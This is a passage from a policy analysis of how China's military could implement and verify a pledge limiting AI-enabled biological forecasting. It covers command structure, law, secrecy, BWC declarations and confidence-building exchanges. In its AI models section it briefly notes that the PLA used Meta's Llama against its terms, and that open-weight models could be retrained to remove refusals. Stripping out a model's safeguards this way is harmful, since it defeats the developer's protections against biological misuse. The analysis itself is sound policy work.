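Xi appointed six other members to the CMC in 2022. By January 2026 he had removed three of them, and that month the defense ministry announced that Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, who ran the Joint Staff Department, were under investigation. Of the six, that left only Zhang Shengmin, who leads the military's anti-corruption inspectors.

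The removal of senior officers makes open defiance of a clear order from Xi less likely, because those who remain know what happened to their superiors. But the removals also leave fewer senior people with the standing to turn a diplomatic pledge into detailed instructions, or to tell Xi that an instruction is unworkable. New appointees would have had no part in agreeing to the pledge. Decisions that a confident general might once have made may now go up to Xi, who has little time to decide which virus forecasts count as harmful.

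Frightened officials may also stop research that the pledge allows. If Xi announced a pledge against AI-enabled biological weapons, a cautious Party committee could halt the vaccine forecast even if the text only restated the BWC, and China would lose defensive research it had never agreed to give up. Or the committee could report full compliance and let the scientists continue, because it thought reporting a problem was riskier than ignoring a forecast nobody had asked about. The dismissals for corruption suggest that senior officers hid serious misconduct from Xi for years, although they had sworn loyalty to him and worked under political commissars.

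### Money from the military and from civilian grants

The PLA plans its spending in five-year periods, and the current one runs from 2026 to 2030. A pledge made in Miami in December 2026 would come after officials had set most research priorities. The CMC can change a plan midway, and unlike the Pentagon it does not need to wait for a legislature to pass a budget. If its departments told AMMS to stop paying for a forecast, the money could stop the same week. The CMC does not publish its research budget in enough detail for outsiders to see the change.

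AMMS scientists also win civilian grants. According to the 2011 history, He Fuchu had led more than ten projects funded by national science programs, the main civilian science foundation and the city of Beijing. He sat on the expert group for biology and medicine in one of those national programs and led a panel on military biotechnology for the PLA's weapons department. Two civilian state programs helped pay for the first trial of the AMMS COVID-19 vaccine.

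This overlap gives the civilian ministries some influence. The science ministry could make its grants conditional on approval for any AI forecast of how a pathogen evades vaccines. The condition would bind AMMS scientists who took the money, and university partners such as Fudan. It would not cover forecasts that the PLA funded itself, so AMMS could move the work to a military budget, much as an American laboratory director could use the laboratory's own funds.

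These scientists would also weigh funding instructions against what Xi has already told them. In March 2020 he visited AMMS and called for a stronger national effort in biosecurity. In remarks collected by Sichuan University, he described major advances in the field as pillars of national strength and demanded more research capacity and strategic reserves. A project leader could sincerely believe that an AI vaccine forecast was what Xi had asked for, so a new order would have to explicitly override the earlier guidance for this class of work.

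### Law and review

Article 61 of China's 2020 Biosecurity Law forbids anyone to develop, make, acquire, store, possess or use biological weapons (China Daily, *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2020). The law's Chinese text also covers defense against biological weapons. But Article 87 leaves the PLA's biosecurity activities to separate rules, which the CMC is to write in line with the law's principles (China Daily).

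The ban on biological weapons in Article 61 is surely one of the principles that Article 87 requires the CMC to follow, so the PLA is not exempt from it, and China would remain bound by the BWC in any case. Article 87 has more effect on how military research is supervised. The law requires civilian laboratories to sort biotechnology research by risk, and to get approval for riskier projects or register them with the authorities. The CMC decides what the equivalent is for AMMS. It does not appear to have published its rules, so an outsider cannot tell whether AMMS must register an AI forecast with anyone.

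China's cybersecurity and data security laws make the same division, leaving military networks and military data to the CMC. If the legislature added a research limit to the Biosecurity Law, universities and companies would have to obey it, but AMMS would probably wait for a CMC rule.

China can pass laws quickly when Xi wants them. In February 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, he called for a biosecurity law as soon as possible, and the legislature passed one that October. But the law had already been on the legislature's 2019 work plan, according to NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. Xi sped up a bill that lawyers were already drafting, and no similar draft is known to exist for a limit on military AI forecasts.

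#### Reviewing new weapons

China, unlike the United States, has a treaty duty to review new weapons. It joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1983. Article 36 requires a member that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use. The United States never ratified the protocol, though the Pentagon reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

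On paper, the Chinese duty begins earlier than the Pentagon's review because it covers the "study" of a weapon as well as its purchase. It could cover a project that used AI to compare ways of spreading a germ, but it would not cover the vaccine forecast, because a forecast made to improve a vaccine is not a weapon or a method of warfare. In 2018, Chinese diplomats told a UN meeting on autonomous weapons that national reviews had some value in preventing misuse. But China has published very little about who conducts its reviews, when they happen or whether a reviewer has ever rejected anything.

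The parent academy has an institute of military law, which Wuthnow lists among the academy's 2017 additions. Its lawyers would be well placed to review AMMS projects, although nothing public shows that they do. But they would work for the same academy as the scientists whose projects they judged. Tucker objected to American departments reviewing their own biodefense work for this reason, and the objection would apply at least as strongly in Beijing.

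#### Ethics committees

Chinese universities and institutes have had to follow national rules on research ethics since December 2023. Ten bodies, including the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, issued the rules together. The military therefore seems to accept ethics review in principle, but it has not explained how the rules work inside a PLA laboratory.

The rules require a second review by outside experts for a short list of sensitive research, including making new species that could seriously affect human health. A computer forecast is not on the list, but AMMS scientists who wanted to build the predicted virus would arguably need this review. American policy since July 2026 also restricts the laboratory step but not most computer work, so the two governments might find it fairly easy to agree on a pledge that did the same.

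Individual scientists can also follow the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a code of conduct that Chinese and foreign experts completed in 2021. Xue Yang (2024), a law professor at Tianjin University, presents the code as a way to build common values among scientists when governments cannot agree on stronger institutions. Fujian Li and Yizhe Li call this approach "soft governance" and connect it mainly with misuse by non-state actors. An AMMS scientist who took the code seriously might object to a dangerous project, but the code would not protect her if an officer ordered her to continue.

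### Secrecy

China revised its State Secrets Law in 2024. The law lists the activities of the armed forces among the subjects that can be secret, and the CMC writes the PLA's own secrecy rules. The revision also required officials to protect "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if it leaked. An official could easily classify a list of AI biodefense projects as one or the other.

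American officials are supposed to leave information unclassified when in doubt, but under China's regulations for civilian bodies, an official who thinks something may be secret and cannot find it in the official categories must protect it first and then ask a higher office to decide. PLA rules are probably no looser. A Chinese project leader who told American scientists about her forecast to reassure them that it was for a vaccine would risk punishment, and she would gain nothing personally if they believed her.

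Xi, like an American president, could authorize an exchange of project lists between the two countries. His officials would then have to decide what to tell the Americans about AMMS, and they would have a strong incentive to leave out anything doubtful. Some of these omissions would be concealment, and the American side might read all of them that way.

Civilian officials in China's biosecurity mechanism may not have access to PLA projects, so the Foreign Ministry could tell Washington that China was complying without knowing whether it was. American diplomats face the same difficulty with special access programs, but for Chinese diplomats it probably extends to most of the Academy of Military Medical Sciences' work for the military.

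### AI models

AMMS would not have to negotiate with a company such as Anthropic, because it can run Chinese open-weight models on its own computers. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) notes that one of them, DeepSeek-V4, also works with several Chinese-made chips, so American chip controls would not necessarily stop AMMS from using it.

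The PLA has already adapted such models. In 2024 researchers including two groups from the Academy of Military Sciences, the parent academy of AMMS, described a chatbot for military intelligence that they had built on Llama, a model from the American company Meta. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company could do little to enforce them. In 2025 Reuters found about a dozen PLA procurement notices that mentioned DeepSeek, and military hospitals began using DeepSeek's models to help doctors plan treatment. Scientists in AMMS's parent academy have therefore used a model without its developer's permission, though none of this shows that AMMS has used a chatbot for threat assessment.

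Chinese AI policy recognizes the biological risk. A committee that sets cybersecurity standards published an AI safety framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025. Both versions warn that AI could help people without expert training make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and the revision advises developers to control the relevant training data. The framework is nonbinding guidance for developers and civilian users. China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, exempt institutions that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, so they would not apply to AMMS.

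A Chinese company could still build refusals into the version it sold to the PLA, as American companies do. No Chinese developer is known to have publicly refused a military request, and doing so would be far riskier in China than Anthropic's refusal was in the United States. If the developer published the model's parameters, AMMS could also retrain the model to remove the refusals.

Only the Central Military Commission could close this gap, by requiring the Academy of Military Medical Sciences to get approval before it ran a forbidden kind of forecast on any model. The rule could also require the Academy to keep logs, but the auditor who read them would work for the PLA and report to the same leadership that had approved the project.

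### Whether centralized command makes the pledge easier to enforce

Xi could arguably apply a pledge to military research more easily than an American president could. He commands the PLA through the Central Military Commission (CMC) and the civilian ministries through the Party, and the National Defense Law puts all defense activity under unified state leadership. No legislature can delay his budget, he doesn't need contractors to agree to new terms, and no company can take him to court. He could cover every PLA laboratory with one CMC rule, while an American president would have to send orders to three departments and amend several contracts.

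The 2017 reorganization supports this up to a point. On July 19, Xi told the parent academy to change, and by early September it had a new structure that included AMMS. By contrast, Nixon's officials took more than two years to hand over part of Fort Detrick. But Xi's order changed little about how scientists chose their work. When Wuthnow looked at the result in early 2019, people at the academy suggested that its scholars still worked mostly in their old communities, at scattered sites, and there were few examples of institutes working together.

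The PLA complied less well with orders to stop doing business. In July 1998 Jiang Zemin, then the CMC chairman, ordered the military to give up its companies, which ranged from hotels to pharmaceutical firms. Units handed over or closed many of them but kept earning money from hospitals, property and other services. In 2016 Xi ordered them to end paid services within three years, and in 2018 officials reported that they had ended more than 100,000 such arrangements. Asia Times described an overhaul of military medical institutes that was meant, among other things, to rein in their profitable sidelines. Medical units had therefore found ways around a direct order for most of twenty years. A pledge that covered forecasts could be even easier to evade, because a forecast is harder to notice than a business.

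These cases suggest that central command helps most when the order is simple and the leader keeps checking that it is followed. Xi could probably close an AMMS laboratory faster than Trump could close an American one. A research limit would be harder to carry out, because thousands of scientists would have to draw the same line between permitted and forbidden forecasts. The American system is slower, but its lawyers and agencies argue about definitions before an order takes effect, and some of those arguments improve the order. Chinese officers have less reason to speak up when they see that a definition makes no sense.

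### Whether quiet evasion is easier without courts, a free press or a legislature

China's courts, newspapers and legislature all answer to the Party, and military courts belong to the PLA itself. The SARS epidemic of 2003 is the strongest evidence that this matters. In early April the health minister said that Beijing had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at the PLA's main hospital, knew that one military hospital was treating about 60 patients. Military hospitals had not been reporting their cases to the city's health officials. Jiang wrote to two Chinese-language television stations, which did not broadcast his letter, and the American magazine *Time* then published the story. Within two weeks the government had dismissed the minister and raised Beijing's count to more than 300.

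Information about SARS patients had to leave the country before the government acted on it, and patients are much harder to hide than computer files. If AMMS continued a forbidden forecast, a worried scientist could complain to her Party committee or to the military's discipline inspectors. She would have little hope of protection if she went to a reporter, a judge or an opposition politician.

American institutions have also been slow. The CIA kept its shellfish toxin for five years after Nixon renounced toxins, and Clear Vision ran for about four years before a newspaper described it. In both cases, though, people outside the chain of command eventually got the facts and questioned officials in public, and the government had to answer. No comparable public inquiry into a Chinese military biology program is known.

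Defenders of the Chinese system could reply that the Party has its own ways of catching violators. Political commissars, auditors and discipline inspectors work throughout the PLA, and they have recently brought down far more senior officers than any American court or congressional committee has. If Xi sincerely wanted the pledge kept, they could search AMMS's files more thoroughly than any outsider would be allowed to, and a project leader who disobeyed would risk prison.

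The two claims therefore concern different kinds of violation. Party inspectors look for people who disobey Xi, and central command gives him power over an AMMS team that ignored his order. Neither would help if Xi signed the pledge and privately told AMMS to continue, because the inspectors would be working for him. An American president could also approve a secret violation, but he would have to worry more than Xi, who has no term limit and no opposition party, about officials telling Congress or a newspaper and about a successor from the other party opening the files.

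Publishing the CMC's rule would help an honest project leader at AMMS, even though it would not remove that difference. She could show her Party committee a written definition and ask whether the vaccine forecast fell under it.

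## How outsiders could tell whether the programs had changed

Foreign governments could read a new Pentagon directive, and the CMC's rule if the CMC published it, but a government that meant to break the pledge could publish the same text. Foreign analysts would therefore have to look for other evidence of change and judge how easily a cheating government could have produced each piece.

### The traces each change would leave

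| Trace | What it could show | Who publishes it | How easily a government could stage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directives and regulations | Someone turned the pledge into an order | The Pentagon publishes many directives; China publishes civilian laws but few CMC rules | Very easily, with a few pages and a signature |
| Budget lines | Money moved away from AI forecasts | The United States in detail; China mostly as broad totals | Easily, by renaming the work |
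| Solicitations and procurement notices | New conditions on research, or different purchases | Both, for work that is not secret | Easily, by making the real purchases in secret |
| Reports to Congress | How many projects reviewers approved or refused | The United States, though some are classified | With difficulty, since lying to Congress is a crime and members can ask questions |
| Scientific papers | What military scientists study | Both | Easily, by withholding papers |
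| Patents | What they have invented | Both, usually 18 months after filing | Easily, since both countries can keep defense patents secret |
| Job postings | New reviewers, or fewer modelers | Both; the PLA advertises for civilian staff | Easily for an advertisement, less so for a working office |
| Yearly BWC declarations | What a government tells other members about its biodefense | Both send them to other governments; the United States also publishes a version | Easily, because nobody checks them |

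Treaty reviews and computer logs might provide the best evidence, but outsiders would see almost none of it unless officials released it.

An analyst in Beijing could follow an American limit through directives, budget documents and congressional hearings, although she would miss anything in a special access program. An analyst in Washington would have to rely more on scattered sources, some of them useful. In 2020, for example, PLA units and state-owned defense companies published more than 66,000 procurement records, and researchers at Georgetown University found 343 contracts for AI equipment among them. But access can shrink, as it did in 2023 when China's largest academic database cut many foreign universities off from dissertations and several other collections.

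A halt in publication is particularly hard to interpret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. If AMMS scientists stopped publishing AI forecasts after a pledge, they might have obeyed it, or their managers might have classified the work.

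### How much a published order should persuade anyone

Outsiders learn little from evidence that a cheating government could easily stage. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a government is complying. She expects a complying government to publish an implementing order with probability 0.8, and a cheating one to do so with probability 0.5, to look honest. Seeing the order should then raise her estimate of compliance only to about 62 percent. These numbers are invented, but the method works with any others.

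When the order appears, the probability that the government is complying is:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.40 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.62

Suppose 80 of 100 complying governments would publish an order, and so would 50 of 100 cheating ones. Of those 130 orders, 80 would come from complying governments. An outside observer who had put the chance of compliance at 50 percent should therefore raise it to about 62 percent after seeing a government publish its order.

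If no order appeared, her confidence that the government was complying should fall to 20 ÷ 70, or about 29 percent, because only 20 of the complying governments would stay silent, compared with 50 of the cheating ones. This assumes that the government normally publishes its orders. For the CMC, she might put the probability of a published order at 0.2 if it is complying and 0.1 if it is cheating. Its silence would then lower her confidence only to about 47 percent. A missing American order would therefore be a much stronger warning than a missing Chinese one.

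A trace that is costly to fake would move her much further. Suppose a government let foreign scientists interview the vaccine-forecast team and compare its computer logs with its approvals. A complying government might refuse because of secrecy, so she gives it a probability of 0.6. A cheating government would risk exposure, so she gives it 0.1:

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 0.86

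The ratio between the two probabilities determines how much each piece of evidence should change her estimate. It is 1.6 for the order and 6 for the interviews. Five pieces of evidence as weak as the order would together raise her estimate to about 91 percent, but only if they were independent. A government that staged an order would probably also stage the press release, the job advertisement and the paragraph in its budget, so all five might be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

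Nixon handed the laboratories at Fort Detrick to cancer researchers, a visible change that would have been hard to reverse. There is no obvious equivalent for AI forecasts. A government could disband a modeling team and send its members to civilian jobs, but it could hire them back within weeks.

### What the yearly declarations contain

Both governments already describe their biodefense programs to other BWC members once a year. Members agreed in 1986 to exchange information that would reduce suspicion. UNODA's *Confidence Building Measures*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office, lists the subjects that the declarations now cover:

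- research centers and laboratories, and national biodefense programs
- outbreaks of infectious disease and similar events caused by toxins
- the publication of research results
- laws and regulations
- past offensive and defensive programs
- vaccine factories

Each declaration covers the previous calendar year and is due by April 15. If Trump and Xi made the pledge in December 2026 and their departments issued orders in 2027, the first declarations to describe the change would arrive in spring 2028.

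A government uses the biodefense form to summarize its program's aims and funding and to describe each main facility, including its floor area, staff and publications. The vaccine forecast could easily be missing from such a summary, because it needs hardly any floor space and the form has no separate entry for AI.

Every member can read every declaration, but each government decides whether to publish its own. In 2023, 104 countries submitted declarations, and only 31 made theirs public. The United States files a public version and a restricted one. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China has filed every year since 1989 and that its declarations cover biodefense research. Those declarations do not appear to be public, so outside scientists can compare the public American version with budgets and published papers but cannot check China's declarations in the same way.

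The public knows about China's declarations partly through American complaints. According to the State Department's 2022 compliance report, quoted in The Washington Times, China has never declared two sites, in Beijing and Lingbao, where the department believes the country once produced biological weapons. In April 2025, the department reported that the Chinese military was using AI in its biological and toxin research, according to The Washington Times (2025). If China disputes this, a few sentences in its declaration about how military scientists use AI would at least give American officials something specific to check. The United States has also left things out of its declarations, including three secret projects that The New York Times revealed in 2001.

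Experts who work with the declarations see some value in them but do not think they can prove compliance. Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 of these experts in 2023 and early 2024 for *BWC confidence-building measures*, including several State Department officials but nobody listed as Chinese. Many worried that governments leave things out, by accident or on purpose. There is no formal process for checking a declaration or asking the government that filed it to explain it, and the BWC's small office in Geneva may only report who took part. The declarations are also hard to read because governments can file in any of six languages. One interviewee recalled an estimate that translating them all by hand would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half of the convention's budget.

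Several delegations told Shearer and colleagues that compiling a declaration had taught them what their own agencies were doing. This may be the more useful effect for a pledge, because an American official who had to ask every department about AI forecasts might find one that nobody had reviewed.

The two governments could agree to improve their declarations without waiting for the other BWC members. Each could add a paragraph on AI to its biodefense form, and they could meet once a year to ask each other about it. Interviewees wanted these questions to be friendly requests for context, because a government that felt audited might report less. Several interviewees saw another transparency proposal, Russia's call for members to declare military biological work outside their own territory, as a political move that could make legitimate foreign aid look sinister. China has made accusations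 about American-backed laboratories abroad, so American negotiators would probably be suspicious if China made the same proposal.

### Why better evidence might not reassure a rival

On the day of the September summit, Nathan Paxton, who directs biological policy work at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), argued in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* that perception may drive the risk of AI-enabled biological weapons more than capability does. He also doubts that facts alone determine how governments see each other's biological research.

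The use of a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent. When Anthropic looked for misuse of its models, it had to consider things like the user's institution and whether the user had hidden their location. A state's intent is even harder to read because it comes from long-term goals, such as security, prestige or the survival of the regime, that form long before any laboratory work begins.

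Paxton then draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders tend to assume the worst of a rival and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. Prominent Americans want to keep the country's lead in AI and keep China out, and some also warn that the technology could end humanity. Chinese leaders might reasonably ask what the United States would do with such a lead, and might think it more likely that the United States wants biological weapons. This is an example of the security dilemma, in which one country's steps to protect itself frighten another, which responds in ways that frighten the first.

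The same reasoning applies to the vaccine forecast, since Chinese soldiers may be using a similar vaccine. The better American models are, the more threatening the forecast looks to the Chinese government.

Paxton's account of Chinese thinking is largely inference, though it fits what some China specialists say. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University wrote in War on the Rocks' *Triumph or Procrastination?* that China suspects American talk of AI safety is a way to keep China in second place. Chinese officials who suspect this could see a proposed limit on AI in biology as another attempt to hold them back.

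Visible internal limits would probably reduce the fear a little, because they address the worry that defense laboratories are using AI to study attack. They would also give Chinese officials who favored restraint evidence to cite. But they would not reduce the American lead in AI, which Paxton argues is the source of the fear. Disclosure could even increase the fear. If the Pentagon announced that reviewers had approved 40 vaccine forecasts, some readers in Beijing would pay more attention to the number of forecasts than to the careful review.

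Suspicion also changes how people weigh evidence. If an analyst thinks a cheating United States would publish an order with probability 0.75 instead of 0.5, seeing one should raise her confidence that the country is complying only from 50 to 52 percent. Soviet recruiters were still telling scientists that the Americans were cheating years after Nixon had given up the US biological weapons factory and stocks.

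### Whether the more open country would bind only itself

Many American officials would object that a pledge would restrain the United States but not China. An American research limit would appear in directives and contracts, government lawyers would apply it, and the press might report a violation. China could sign the same text and continue in secret. The United States would then have fewer forecasts and slower vaccines, and would know no more about AMMS than before. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reports that senior officials already doubt that anyone could enforce or verify an AI agreement with China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in The Standard's *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, thinks cooperation will be necessary in the long run but calls China's willingness to make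 and keep robust commitments on AI safety "low".

Supporters can reply that the Biological Weapons Convention already bans both countries from developing biological weapons, with or without AI. If the United States is complying, it gives up nothing by repeating that commitment. It would also benefit from clearer rules on defensive work whatever China did, because program managers would know which forecasts needed approval and American diplomats could better answer accusations about Fort Detrick.

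This reply works well for a restatement of the BWC and for a rule that requires senior approval. It is much weaker for a ban on protective forecasts, because the BWC allows them. The objection would be right if one country obeyed the ban and the other ignored it. The White House could limit the damage by setting an end date for any ban and renewing it only if China had completed an agreed set of exchanges. But openness also makes an American promise more credible to foreign readers, because American violations are more likely to come out, and American negotiators could ask for something in return.

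### Exchanges that could add evidence

Diplomats call such voluntary steps confidence-building measures. They can help rivals communicate in a crisis, but they usually lack verification or enforcement and are easy to abandon, according to War on the Rocks (2026). In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under a European agreement. These measures are unlikely to deter a government that has decided to attack, though a sudden break from the usual pattern can give early warning. Negotiators may also come to treat the talks as an achievement in themselves.

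The easiest step would be for each country to tell the other which office is responsible for the pledge. Naming an office proves very little by itself, but if American officials sent the Chinese office a detailed question about which forecasts needed approval and got a sensible answer within a few weeks, they would learn that somebody in the PLA had the job. This would be useful because it is unclear who would write the Chinese rule.

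Sharing review procedures would reveal more. The Pentagon has already published its treaty-compliance directive, so it would disclose little new, whereas the CMC would have to disclose rules it does not publish. Each side could also review the same hypothetical projects, starting with something like the vaccine forecast, and compare its decisions with the other's. Neither would have to disclose a real project, and the comparison would soon show whether they meant the same thing by "more harmful". A government could fake its answers, but keeping them consistent over 20 cases would take almost as much work as having a real procedure. The exchange could fit into the existing talks, since Bessent said in November that the two sides would share ways of testing advanced AI systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

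Laboratory visits would be the hardest to arrange, but they have been tried before. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four sites of Biopreparat, the Soviet germ weapons enterprise. Their hosts had cleaned up and prepared cover stories, but the visitors still saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine research, and they left more suspicious than they had arrived. That December Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, joined a Soviet visit to Fort Detrick, Pine Bluff and other American sites. He later wrote that the visit convinced him the American program was over, but that his superiors wanted a report with the opposite conclusion. Under a 1992 agreement, the United States, Britain and Russia visited more civilian sites but could not agree on access to Russia's military laboratories, and the visits soon stopped.

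Those visitors could look at fermenters and test chambers, but visitors to an AI project would see people at desks. They would need interviews and a selection of computer logs, which both militaries would be reluctant to show. American law is another obstacle. Since 1999 it has barred the defense secretary from approving contacts with the PLA that would create a security risk by exposing certain subjects, including biological defense and access to Pentagon laboratories. Officials would have to argue that a visit created no such risk, or ask Congress to change the law.

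Briefings between military doctors would be easier to arrange, because the 1999 law makes an exception for humanitarian work. In 2014 a Chinese hospital ship joined an American-led naval exercise near Hawaii, and doctors from the two navies visited each other's ships. Doctors could discuss outbreaks, vaccine safety and how they decide which soldiers to vaccinate. They would learn almost nothing about secret forecasts, but if they met every year they would get to know who works on what. An American doctor might then notice, as Flerov did, when a Chinese vaccine researcher stopped publishing and attending meetings. Other disputes could interrupt this contact, as in 2018, when the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to the naval exercise over the South China Sea.
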